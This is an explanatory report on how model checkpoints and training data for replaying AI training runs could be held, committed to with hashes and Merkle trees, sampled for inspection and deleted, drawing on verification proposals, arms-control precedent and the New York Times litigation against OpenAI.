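# Custody, escrow and verified destruction of the model weights and training data used to replay AI training runs

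## Which files a replay needs and where copies of them arise

Replay is a proposed way of checking how an AI model was trained. The developer keeps a detailed record of the training, and an inspector re-runs short pieces of it on suitable computers to check whether the results match the recorded ones. This requires files that developers guard closely, namely saved states of the model and the exact data used to train it. Custody concerns who should hold these files, how both sides can know that nobody has swapped or copied them, and what anyone can show afterwards about whether the inspector's copies were deleted. No regulator or treaty body is publicly known to run such a system. The evidence comes from technical proposals, cryptographic results, early hardware experiments, and practice in arms control, litigation and key management.

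### From a training step to a training record

A large language model is a program plus a long list of numbers, the weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by repeating one operation, the training step, many thousands of times. In each step, the computers run the model on a batch of text, measure how badly it predicted that text, and calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error. These directions of change form the gradient, which software called the optimizer uses to compute new weights. Batches are large. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 400 billion weights, gives a batch of 134,217,728 tokens (words or fragments of words) for the later part of a run over 17 trillion tokens.

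The optimizer also carries information from one step to the next. Adam, for years the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages, called moments, make up the optimizer state. Resuming training from the weights without the optimizer state produces a different next step. A checkpoint for replay therefore needs both, as Shavit (2023) notes in a footnote to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Developers already save checkpoints routinely.

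The training data are stored in data shards, files that each hold one portion of the data in the order the run used it. The order matters because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The training record consists of the checkpoints, the shards, the code, the settings and the random seeds (the starting values from which software derives its random choices).

The "settings" include details of how the computation was run, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists what someone must record to repeat a computation exactly on NVIDIA hardware: the chip model, the exact weights, how the work was split across chips, the software versions with any custom code, and the batch sizes. This list is for inference,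 the use of a finished model. Training also computes gradients and combines them across chips, and rounding can differ in both steps.

### How an inspector replays a segment

The piece of training between two saved checkpoints is a segment, and it is the unit of replay. Shavit takes the procedure from earlier work on proving ownership of a model:

1. The developer gives the inspector commitments to the files, short values that fix each file's content without showing it.
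2. The inspector chooses a segment.
3. The replay machines load the checkpoint at the start of the segment.
4. They run the recorded batches in the recorded order, with the recorded code, settings and seeds.
5. They compare the weights they arrive at with the recorded checkpoint at the end.

The last step usually allows for some error, because of the rounding. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, accept a segment if, with high probability,

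‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖) < ε

where W₀ is the recorded start, W₁ the recorded end, Ŵ₁ the replayed end and ε a small agreed limit. In words, the gap between the two ends must be small compared with the distance that the weights travelled during the segment. This comparison is separate from the check on the files themselves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies replay to commercial fine-tuning, keeps the two apart: matching hashes show that the files are intact, and matching numbers within a tolerance show that the computation was right.

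Replaying a whole run would take as much computing as the original run, so inspectors would replay only a sample. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small model of 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, dividing the run into 18 segments. They propose running tests that need little computing on every segment and replaying only the suspicious ones. One test relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on data it has just seen, so the data used in a segment should stand out at the checkpoint that ends it. With a 1 percent sample of the data, the tests add about 1.3 percent to the computing used for the original run. However, they need the weights from every checkpoint, so an inspector who uses them must have access to far more files than the two checkpoints needed to replay a single segment.

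### Why regulators and treaty partners might want this

Training a permitted model looks much like training a forbidden one from the outside, because both use the same chips and differ in their code and data. With a checked training record, an inspector could establish how much computation a run used, whether the data contained material such as code for cyberattacks, and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. Shavit considers both a government overseeing companies within its borders and states checking one another under an agreement.

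The second case is harder, since no state can order another to open its files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust that others are doing the same. Replay would be one part of a larger check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector confirms entries by partly re-running them, and the data center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a hidden training run. The paper calls the trusted computing site this requires "a tall order". All of this is still at the proposal stage.

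### How large the files are

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Training software commonly also keeps a 32-bit version, the master weights, because many updates are so small that 16-bit rounding would erase them. The master weights add 4 TB, and Adam's two moments, also at 32 bits, add 8 TB, for a checkpoint of 14 TB. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), on the training of a 120-billion-weight model, gives the same ratio for the two moments, about 800 gigabytes (GB) per 100 billion weights. If the developer keeps 200 checkpoints, they take up 2.8 petabytes (PB), or 2,800 TB.

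Published models match the size assumed here but not the optimizer. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, reports one trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any given token, and training on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model was trained with a variant of Muon, which keeps one running average per weight, while Adam keeps two. With the same assumptions about precision, this reduces a checkpoint to about 10 TB and the set of 200 to 2 PB. Trinity Large also used Muon, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports Muon for most of the model and a version of Adam for the rest. So 14 TB is on the high side for a trillion weights today. But models have grown, and Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion weights, which would take 28 to 39 TB per checkpoint.

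The data are small by comparison. At four bytes a token, all 15.5 trillion tokens of Kimi K2 take up 62 TB, less than five of the 14 TB checkpoints. One segment out of 200 would cover 77.5 billion tokens, or 310 GB, and about 580 steps at Trinity's batch size. (Images and video would change this picture.)

Keeping everything would add around 3 percent to the cost of Kimi K2's main training run, which is tolerable but not trivial for a regulator hoping to keep the burden near 1 percent. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 price of $90 for a 2 TB solid-state drive, so 2.8 PB would take 1,400 drives and cost $126,000, before backups. They also use a rate of $2 per hour for an H100, a common AI chip. At that rate the training run would cost roughly $4 million, assuming six operations per active weight per token (the usual rule of thumb) and chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed. Replaying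 one segment would take about 10,000 chip-hours, or 430 chips for a day.

The same price also makes a stolen copy cheap to store. A thief needs only the finished model's 16-bit weights to use it, and these would roughly fill a single $90 drive.

### One segment, and every copy of it

If the inspector picks one segment of the trillion-weight model's training run, the replay requires that segment's starting checkpoint, data shards and end checkpoint, which total about 28 TB. If the replay were exact to the last bit, a commitment to the end checkpoint could replace the checkpoint itself, which would halve the volume. Any copy made for the replay is an inspection copy, even if it exists only in memory for a few seconds.

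| Copy | Size | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's original | 2.8 PB of checkpoints, 62 TB of data, plus backups | Developer's storage |
| Deposit, if the parties agree on one | The same, or a few kilobytes if it holds only decryption keys | A third party's storage |
| Files in transit | 28 TB | Portable drives, or buffers in network equipment |
| Files on arrival | 28 TB | Disks at the replay site |
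| Loaded copy | 14 TB plus working space | Memory of the host computers and of at least 175 chips with 80 GB each |
| Intermediate states | 14 TB at a time, about 580 in succession | The same memory, and disks if the software saves its progress |
| Replayed end checkpoint | Up to 14 TB | Memory, then possibly disk |
| Logs | Small, unless a crash writes out the memory | Disks and monitoring systems |
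| Verdict | One bit, pass or fail | Both parties' files |

The replay produces its own end checkpoint, in addition to the files the developer delivered. If the comparison allows a tolerance, this checkpoint may differ from the developer's file in the last digits of many weights, which gives it a completely different hash but leaves it just as valuable to a thief. An inspector who searches the site for the hashes of the delivered files and finds none has therefore not shown that the model is gone. The replay's intermediate states pose the same problem, since each is a working model a few steps earlier or later than the one on record.

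A replay's verdict can also leak information. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, notes that a malicious device can leak one bit each time it fails on purpose, and suggests that the parties agree on how many faults to allow before becoming suspicious. One bit is negligible compared with 2 TB of weights, but it may matter for a short secret, such as whether the developer used a certain method.

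The number of table rows that apply depends on the design of the inspection. In Cankaya's design, the developer stores the readable files, the inspector receives only hashes, and the replay happens inside the developer's own facility, so no file travels to an outside site, but there are still copies in memory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor request the data behind chosen hashes and have it sent to a privacy-preserving verification facility, so that design does involve a transfer.

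### Two fears

The inspector worries that files have been substituted or left out. A successful replay shows that the recorded starting weights and data produce the recorded final weights, but not that the record belongs to the run that took place. Choi and colleagues describe a developer who splices the first part of one run to the last part of another. Only the segment at the join would fail a replay, and an inspector who samples 5 of 200 segments at random has a 2.5 percent chance of picking it. This is part of the reason for their low-compute tests. Baker and colleagues describe a cruder trick, in which the "training" code overwrites the weights with ready-made values hidden in the data.

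A developer could also deliberately lose an incriminating checkpoint and blame a disk failure. Cankaya would therefore treat any missing or mismatched file as a failure of the challenge. This rule is hard to avoid, since losing files would otherwise be the easiest way to cheat. But disks do fail, and Cankaya concedes that a mismatch does not show whether fraud or a fault caused it. An honest developer could therefore fail the challenge because of a fault, which gives it a reason to want the files stored safely.

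The developer fears theft. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) warns of a growing risk of model theft by sophisticated adversaries, and under a treaty the inspector may be one of them. Cankaya's worst case is an inspecting government that colludes with its own companies to take the weights, code and data. The data can also contain sensitive information, such as medical records or classified intelligence.

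Much of the technical work on replay does not address this fear. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer can trust the inspector with everything, and leave confidentiality to later research. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for fine-tuning, likewise checks states that the developer discloses. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to show the files, but in 2023 Shavit judged them too inefficient for long stretches of training on models with billions of weights. The newer proofs that *ReplayAudit* surveys are mostly for fine-tuning, including some for LoRA, a light form that trains a small set of added weights.

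Taking the files out of the developer's sole control makes substitution harder but theft easier. Any custodian, meaning whoever holds a file and answers for it at a given moment, has to satisfy both sides. The developer can keep the files and produce them when the inspector asks. An escrow agent, a third party, can hold the files or the keys to them and release them only on agreed conditions. Or the two sides can place the files in a joint facility, a replay site that neither can use alone, similar to the neutral cluster that Shavit proposes.

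## Fixing the files in advance with cryptographic commitments

Whoever holds the files, the inspector needs to know that the checkpoint produced at an inspection is the one the developer saved during training. The developer does not want to hand over a second copy for comparison, but can give the inspector a commitment instead. To make one, the developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value (32 bytes with the common function SHA-256), and gives the inspector only that value. Months later, the developer opens the commitment by producing the file, and the inspector hashes it and checks that the result matches the earlier value.

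### Binding and hiding

A commitment is binding if the developer cannot find a second file that matches it, and hiding if the inspector can learn nothing about the file from it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed using both properties in talks with North Korea. North Korea could hand over a short hash of a complete list of its nuclear sites at the outset, then reveal the list site by site as the talks advanced. It would be in much the same position as a developer, since it would have to give a full account but would fear how the other side could use it.

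Binding depends on how much computation a forgery would take. To find two files with the same n-bit hash by brute force, a forger needs about 2^(n/2) attempts, or 2^128 for SHA-256. At 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed that Cankaya and colleagues take from Bitcoin-mining chips, one chip would need about 5 × 10^16 years. A flaw in the hash function is more likely than a brute-force forgery. Researchers have produced two different PDFs with the same hash under the older function SHA-1, a break that cryptographers had expected for years. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest that each side pick a hash function it trusts and that the parties combine the two, so that a forger would have to break both. If doubts arise later, the parties can make new commitments with other functions, but only if someone still has the files, because a new hash must be computed from their content.

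A hash of a file does not hide its content if the content is easy to guess. Nobody knows how to run a good hash function backwards, but an inspector can hash likely files and see whether one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip could try 5.2 × 10^20 inputs in a month. For chatbot output, that is enough to recover a meaningful run of up to six tokens if about 1,000 continuations are plausible at each point. The weights of a trained model are far too long and irregular to guess. But the same chip could try a trillion plausible variants of a settings file in less than a second, and an inspector could test for a well-known public dataset by hashing it.

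The remedy is a salt, a random number that the developer hashes together with the file and keeps secret until it opens the commitment. With a salt of 256 random bits, an inspector who guesses the file correctly still cannot confirm the guess. Philippe and colleagues also add a random number from the inspecting side, which shows that the state made the commitment after receiving that number.

Opening a commitment reveals the file. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) avoids this when tracking warheads by combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about a hidden file is true. In 2023, Shavit identified speed as the obstacle to using such proofs for training, and it still is. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that needs up to a second per training step for a model of only 10 million weights.

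### One root for a million shards

A Merkle tree lets the developer give the inspector one hash instead of a separate hash for every file. Suppose the 62 TB of training data in the earlier example fill 2^20 (1,048,576) shards of about 59 MB each. The developer hashes each shard with a different salt, then hashes neighboring results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains after 20 rounds. The inspector needs to store only this 32-byte hash, called the root.

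To open one shard, the developer sends the shard, its salt and 20 hashes, one for the neighbor at each level of the tree. The inspector hashes the shard with the salt, combines the result with the first neighbor, combines that with the second, and after 20 steps compares the outcome with the root. The proof takes up 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, and the other 1,048,575 shards stay hidden. (The first of the 20 hashes belongs to the shard next door, which is why each shard needs its own salt. If the shards shared one, opening a single shard would let the inspector test guesses about its neighbor.)

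The path also fixes the shard's position, since at each level the neighbor is either on the left or on the right. This helps with replay, which depends on the order of the data. Philippe and colleagues use the same feature to tie each entry to a map location. Their grid over North Korea has 151,200 points, and a path of 18 turns gives a point's coordinates. Points without a site get a commitment to "nothing here", so the other side can later ask about any location and hold the state to its answer.

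A second tree can cover the checkpoints. With 200 checkpoints, it needs eight levels and each proof takes 256 bytes. Hashing the two roots together with the hashes of the code, settings and seeds gives one 32-byte commitment to the whole training record.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, use a tree of checkpoints to settle disputes. An auditor repeats the whole run and builds a second tree. If the roots differ, the two parties work down the trees to find the first checkpoint that differs. This works only if an honest repetition gives exactly the same weights, down to the rounding. The trainer therefore computes at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the results, and records the rounding direction in close cases for the auditor to copy. This let them repeat training exactly across three types of NVIDIA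 chip, for models of 23 million and 117 million weights. Nobody would repeat a frontier run in full to settle a dispute, but the method could also be used for single segments, where an exact replay makes the end checkpoint unnecessary.

### Committing before the draw

The developer has to hand over the root before anyone knows which segments the inspector will replay. Otherwise it could wait for the choice, compute those segments properly and invent the rest. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, explicitly assumes that the random selection happens after the provider has finished training and posted its commitments.

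The developer also has an interest in a random draw, because an inspector who drew the segments in private could choose freely and might always ask for the last checkpoint, which is the finished model. Letting the developer choose would be worse, because the developer would open the harmless parts first. Philippe and colleagues discuss the same problem. Picking sites at random would give the United States more confidence, but North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known.

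The two sides can produce the random number together. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol for other random values in their design, and it would also work here. Each side picks a number and publishes a commitment to it. After both commitments are published, the sides reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they match. The result is random if at least one side picked at random. Without the commitments, whoever revealed second could choose a number that gave the result they wanted. Even with them, the side that reveals second learns the result first and can quit if it dislikes the draw, so the rules have to discourage quitting. Srivastava and colleagues fail a trainer in the audit for not supplying a requested value in time, and the same rule could apply to a developer who quits the draw.

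### How many challenges are enough

Suppose a fraction e of the committed items is false or missing, and the inspector challenges k items at random. Each challenge misses the bad items with probability 1 − e, so all k miss them with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^k

With e = 1 percent and k = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The formula allows the inspector to draw the same item twice, and drawing without repeats raises the probability slightly. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues give the example of a file of 10,000 blocks with 1 percent corrupted, where 460 challenges detect the corruption with a probability above 99 percent. The total number of items hardly affects the probability as long as it is much larger than k. An inspector could check a million data shards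 with 300 openings, which come to about 18 GB.

Small frauds are another matter. If a single shard out of 2^20 is false, 300 challenges find it with a probability of 0.03 percent.

Replay is also harder to use because segments are few and expensive. If the developer falsified 1 percent of the 200 segments in the example, or two segments, the inspector must replay 155 to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one. That is more than three quarters of the run and costs about $3 million. If the developer falsified 10 percent, 27 segments would be enough. Replaying long segments is therefore a reasonable way to catch a largely invented run, but it works poorly for brief insertions.

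Shorter segments would help. The example run has roughly 115,000 steps, so replaying 300 single steps would take only about 0.3 percent of the training compute. But the inspector would need the exact state before each of those steps, and storing 115,000 checkpoints of 14 TB each is impractical. Liu and Sharma avoid this by checking during training, while the state is still in memory. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer state and the data at every update, and immediately repeats a random 1 percent of the updates. In tests with models of up to 2 billion weights, it detected nearly all data insertions, removals and substitutions that were large enough to poison a model.

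This made training take up to 19 percent longer in Liu and Sharma's main tests, far more than the 1 percent a regulator might aim for. The checking program also runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot forge or alter it, but a treaty partner might not accept that assumption about a state with a capable intelligence service.

### SciCheck: commit, draw, delete

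Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, combine commitments, random draws and replay in one procedure, meant for scientists who check each other's models. With the developer as the scientist under review, it runs as follows:

1. Before training, the developer posts the dataset, model design, settings and procedure to a shared ledger that shows any later change.
2. During training, it divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each one it saves the starting checkpoint, the list of batches and the final weights.
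3. After each epoch (one pass through the data), it builds a Merkle tree over that epoch's files and posts the root.
4. A random value that did not exist before the posting, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, selects the segments to check.
5. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the others.
6. The inspector checks the kept files against the root, replays them and compares the final weights, within a tolerance.

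The deletions reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. For one model of 300,000 weights, the peak fell from 2,312 MB to 140 MB. If the developer of the trillion-weight model kept only 10 of 200 segments, it would have to guard 280 TB in the long run instead of 2.8 PB. (Large language models often see most of their data only about once, so the developer would have to post a root every so many steps instead of every epoch.) However, the inspector can't go back and check the deleted segments. If a whistleblower names a suspicious week of training a year later, only the hashes will be left, unless the draw selected a segment from that week.

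The experiments used three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and drew 10 segments per run. SciCheck rejected every run in which the developer had corrupted the training data or flipped the signs of gradients, since tampering of this kind affects every segment. Invented training was harder to catch. Here the cheating developer trained for part of the run and made up the rest:

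| Share of the run invented | Highest pass rate the formula predicts | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent comes from the image classifier, where 22 of 45 cheating runs passed. In 21 of them, the inspector drew no segment with invented steps. In the other, the inspector drew a partly invented segment, but 35 of its 50 steps were real and the error stayed within the tolerance. The tolerance was loose because this network's computations do not repeat exactly, and SciCheck also rejected 4.4 percent of the network's honest runs. The formula therefore holds only if replay reliably distinguishes false segments from true ones. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that checking 29 segments would catch 95 percent of runs in which a tenth was invented.

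SciCheck also runs a statistical test on the gradients that the developer reports, but this test could not distinguish invented runs from honest ones, so detection depended mostly on replay. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the full check required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, because the inspector trains a reference model for comparison. No inspector could afford a reference run for a frontier model. An inspector could use replay alone, but would need another way to set the tolerance, which SciCheck derives from the reference run.

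Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger, and in their experiments they drew all the segments at the start. If a live version used a fixed number of draws, the developer would know after the tenth and final draw that nobody would check the rest of the run, and could safely fabricate it. To prevent this, they suggest drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the developer can't use past draws to predict later ones. Even then, a developer who tampered with one segment to plant a backdoor would face only a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of detection in runs like theirs.

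### Hashes taken from the network cable

In SciCheck the developer computes the hashes, so it could hash files that the training never used. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) gives this task to a neutral platform, which runs the training itself and signs hashes of the data and the finished model. The prototype allows only a few approved TensorFlow procedures, because a user who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record. A frontier developer would be very unlikely to accept that restriction, and both sides would have to trust the platform's operator.

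Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid relying on anyone whom both sides must trust. They propose a device that hashes all traffic on the cables between a data center and the outside world. It sends only the hashes to the inspector, over a separate optical fiber. A passive splitter on this fiber, which diverts part of the light, gives the developer a copy of everything the inspector receives. The developer knows what data went through the cables, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that the device is not leaking anything in their place. The device could also leak information through the timing of the hashes. To prevent this, the developer controls a second unit that forwards them at fixed intervals, and another splitter lets the inspector's side confirm that this unit has not altered them.

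To answer a later challenge, the developer must know which data each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 network packets, and the developer keeps a table showing, for instance, that one hash covers all 120 tokens of one chatbot answer and the first 30 of the next. The verification facility uses this information to rebuild the 150 packets and hash them again. The developer must store everything the device has hashed for as long as the agreement requires. For 100,000 chips serving chatbot users, the upper estimate for storage is 1,260 PB a year, which would fit on hard drives costing €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

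So far this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The design only partly suits replay, because they developed it for traffic from finished models. Data shards entering the data center and checkpoints leaving it would pass the device, but a checkpoint that stays on disks inside would not. Cankaya and colleagues plan to add taps on the internal network.

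### A false record, a lost file and a second copy

When an opened file matches its commitment, the inspector knows that its content has not changed since it was hashed, but not whether that content was true. A developer could train a forbidden model and commit to records of a permitted run that never took place, and every file it opened would still match.

An inspector can easily expose some of these fictions by comparing hashes, without opening any files. If a developer commits to segments from one run and submits the model from another, the hash at the end of one segment may differ from the hash at the start of the next, or the last hash may not match the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this comparison but did not include it in their tests. A developer who knows about it will hide the switch between runs inside a segment, where the hashes do not show it.

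Choi and colleagues close off a subtler trick, in which the developer crafts training data that steer the weights toward a model it already has. They derive the random seed s from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, ∘ means joining values end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data therefore reshuffles everything, and the developer cannot know which weights a given data point will meet. The method needs the data in advance, so it does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training material along the way.

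A commitment also cannot reveal a run that the developer left out entirely. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to catch such omissions. In their scheme, if the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea must show that the site is on the list or admit inspectors. Training runs have no coordinates, so the nearest equivalent is a register of what each chip did, as Scher and Thiergart describe. A hidden run would leave a gap in that register.

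A commitment also remains valid after the file is lost or deleted, so it cannot show that the developer still has the file. *OVIG* assumes that the provider keeps its evidence available. Ateniese and colleagues developed a way for customers to check that a storage company still has their files, since the company might hide a loss to protect its reputation. The customer attaches a tag to each block before handing over the file and later asks about randomly chosen blocks. The company can answer only if it has those blocks, and the answer is little more than a kilobit, however large the file. Because random challenges can miss small losses, the scheme also adds redundant blocks from which the customer can repair minor damage. A correct answer shows that the company could read those blocks at that moment, but not that it will keep them or that nobody else has them.

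A commitment can't show whether a file has been copied, and this limitation matters most to the developer. Philippe and colleagues want inspectors to tag warheads with unique identifiers, which makes sense because a warhead can be in only one place, but a file can be in many. A copied checkpoint has the same hash as the original and opens the same commitment. An inspector can therefore confirm that the developer produced the right file even if a thief has a copy.

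Commitments also cannot be used to verify deletion, because after a replay an inspector has the same hash whether they erased the inspection copy or secretly kept it.

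## Leaving the files with the developer

Leaving the files with the developer avoids disputes over whether an inspector erased a copy, because the inspector never receives one. The developer keeps the checkpoints, data shards and code in readable form, and the inspector keeps only the commitments. The developer produces a file only when the inspector issues a challenge. Cankaya's design for rival states goes further than most, since no confidential data leave the developer's facility, even in encrypted form. The technical case for developer custody rests on proposals like this one, while evidence of how it goes wrong comes mainly from litigation, where companies routinely hold the records their opponents want to see.

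### What developer custody saves

The argument for leaving the files with the developer is that it already has them on site and spends money protecting them. Any other holder would add a second copy, a second building and a second set of employees whom a thief could bribe.

Developer custody does create some new copies at rest, though. Without a duty to the inspector, a developer could delete most intermediate checkpoints once a run had ended well. The duty means keeping all 200 checkpoints in the trillion-weight example, plus backups, perhaps for years. The later checkpoints are nearly as good as the finished model, so a thief who gets into the archive has many files to choose from. But because nobody needs the archive for daily work, the developer can keep it offline and guard it more strictly than the weights that serve customers.

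The claim that thieves get no new target is more convincing, at least for storage. It is weaker for replay, because the inspector's equipment has to work on the files somewhere, and Cankaya counts every replay site as another place where information could leak. Cankaya sees two ways to limit this risk. Putting a site inside each of the developer's facilities avoids moving the files, but creates more places to guard. A few shared sites would be easier to guard, but would require a secure way to move the files.

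The weakest premise is that the inspector gives up nothing by leaving the files with the developer. Commitments prevent the developer from swapping a file but not from losing it, and the developer has the best opportunity to lose a file that might incriminate it.

### How a challenge runs

Cankaya's design relies on the devices that hash traffic on the network cables. The developer stores the traffic, or keeps it in a form that lets it reproduce the same bits, along with a manifest showing which hashes belong to which file. If the developer shares the manifest, the inspector can challenge a particular file instead of a long stretch of hashes. The manifest is only the developer's claim, but the replay can check it.

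The inspector can send a challenge at any time while both the hashes and the files exist. The challenge travels over a one-way link into a sealed room on the developer's site. The developer supplies the matching files, the manifest entries and the settings needed for the replay. If the challenged hashes pass, the inspector learns only that they passed.

Cankaya distinguishes three ways in which this can go wrong:

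- The file is missing or does not match its hash. The developer has failed the challenge outright.
- The file matches, but the replay gives a different result. The developer may have given false settings or done something other than it stated, or the equipment may be at fault, so the parties investigate.
- The two sides' machines disagree with each other. No result leaves the room, and the parties investigate that too.

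The design therefore treats a missing file more severely than a failed replay. This makes sense because a replay depends on both sides' equipment, while the developer alone controls storage.

### Three rules for a missing file

Automatic failure is the simplest rule, but it seems unfair to an honest developer that keeps only one copy of everything. Suppose that 1 percent of drives fail in a year and that each 14 TB checkpoint fills seven 2 TB drives. An inspector who draws 27 segments after a year needs up to 54 checkpoints, which fill 378 drives. If all 54 are needed, the developer has a 98 percent chance of being unable to produce at least one checkpoint.

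Keeping a second copy of every drive lowers the chance of a loss to about 4 percent. It is better to add four drives to every ten and code the data so that any ten of the 14 are enough to restore everything. This lowers the chance to less than 1 in 100,000 and requires about $50,000 in extra drives at the price used earlier. A developer who can afford a $4 million training run can afford those drives, so disk failure is a poor excuse for missing files.

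These figures hold only if drives fail independently. An honest developer should worry mainly about accidents that can destroy many drives at once, such as a fire, a software bug or an engineer's mistaken command.

A tolerated error rate would protect an honest developer from such bad luck by excusing a few missing files. But a dishonest developer can exploit the same allowance by claiming to have lost any false file that is drawn for a challenge. The following figures assume 300 challenges, a dishonest developer that has falsified 1 percent of its data shards, and an honest one that has accidentally lost 0.1 percent.

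| Missing files excused | Dishonest developer caught | Honest developer failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 26% |
| 1 | 80% | 4% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.03% |

Excusing three files would require about 775 challenges to bring detection back to 95 percent. That is bearable for data shards, which are cheap to open, but not for segments, which are expensive to replay. (Cankaya's own allowance for faults is a different thing, since it concerns leaks through malfunctioning devices, not missing files.)

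The third rule is to investigate each loss, much as American courts do. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may repair the harm when a party carelessly loses electronic evidence, but may tell a jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to that party only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. This is fairer than automatic failure, but it requires a judge with power over both parties, which rival states do not have. It also requires evidence of intent, which tends to be more sensitive than the missing file. For example, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that the court in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over Slack messages and emails that discussed its deletion of pirated books. A government would probably not open its laboratories' internal messages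 to a rival because a disk had failed.

Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each with more disclosure than the last, that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. The specific steps remain an open question.

### Why plausible accidents weaken deterrence

Cankaya's system does not need to make cheating impossible. It assumes a cheater who wants to stay hidden, and deters that cheater if

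p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the gain from cheating. But a missing file costs the cheater something only if the other side treats it as cheating. If a is the chance of that, the condition becomes

p × a × C > G

With p at 95 percent and a at 1, the penalty has to be slightly larger than the gain. If the other side accepts half of all losses as accidents, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain. A state that knows which accidents are believable can also prepare them in advance.

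Treating every fault as a violation restores the deterrent but risks false accusations. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly under such accusations, and cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons as an example of escalation on ambiguous evidence.

Replay can sometimes recover a lost checkpoint. If the training repeats exactly, the developer can load the previous checkpoint, run the segment again and produce a file with the right hash. In the running example this costs about $20,000 in computing. Nobody has to trust the developer's explanation for the loss, because the matching hash shows that the file is the original, and a developer who invented the checkpoint cannot rebuild it by training. If the training repeats only approximately, the rebuilt file will have a different hash. The inspector can then skip the missing checkpoint and replay two segments, from the checkpoint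 before it to the checkpoint after it. This doubles the cost and gives rounding errors more time to grow, which makes a small fraud harder to detect.

A lost shard of training data can't be recomputed the way a lost checkpoint can, but a full extra copy of the 62 TB would cost only about $2,800. A sensible rule would therefore fail the developer for any missing shard, but give it a deadline to rebuild a missing checkpoint at its own expense.

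A file that disappears just after the draw also deserves more suspicion than one the developer reported lost months before. An inspector who ran the possession checks that Ateniese and colleagues devised every month would find large losses before any draw took place. A developer could still report in advance that its false files were lost, so the rules would have to limit early reports as well.

### The erased search results in the New York Times case

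The best-documented example of inspecting a developer's training data on the developer's own machines comes from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. The Times and its fellow plaintiffs, the Daily News newspapers, wanted to find their articles in OpenAI's training data. OpenAI kept the data on its own systems and put several hundred terabytes into storage for the plaintiffs to inspect. It also built a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a larger one) for searching the data and installed hundreds of software tools, though not everything the plaintiffs requested.

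The inspection began in October 2024, and the two sides disagreed about it almost at once. In a joint letter to the court, the News Plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and 27 person-days of work by lawyers and experts, with no end in sight. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs' consultants had overwhelmed the file system with badly formed searches, and that the disruptions stopped once the consultants managed their use of the machine better. Both accounts are plausible. Because OpenAI was running the equipment used to inspect its own files, every fault raised the question of which side had caused it.

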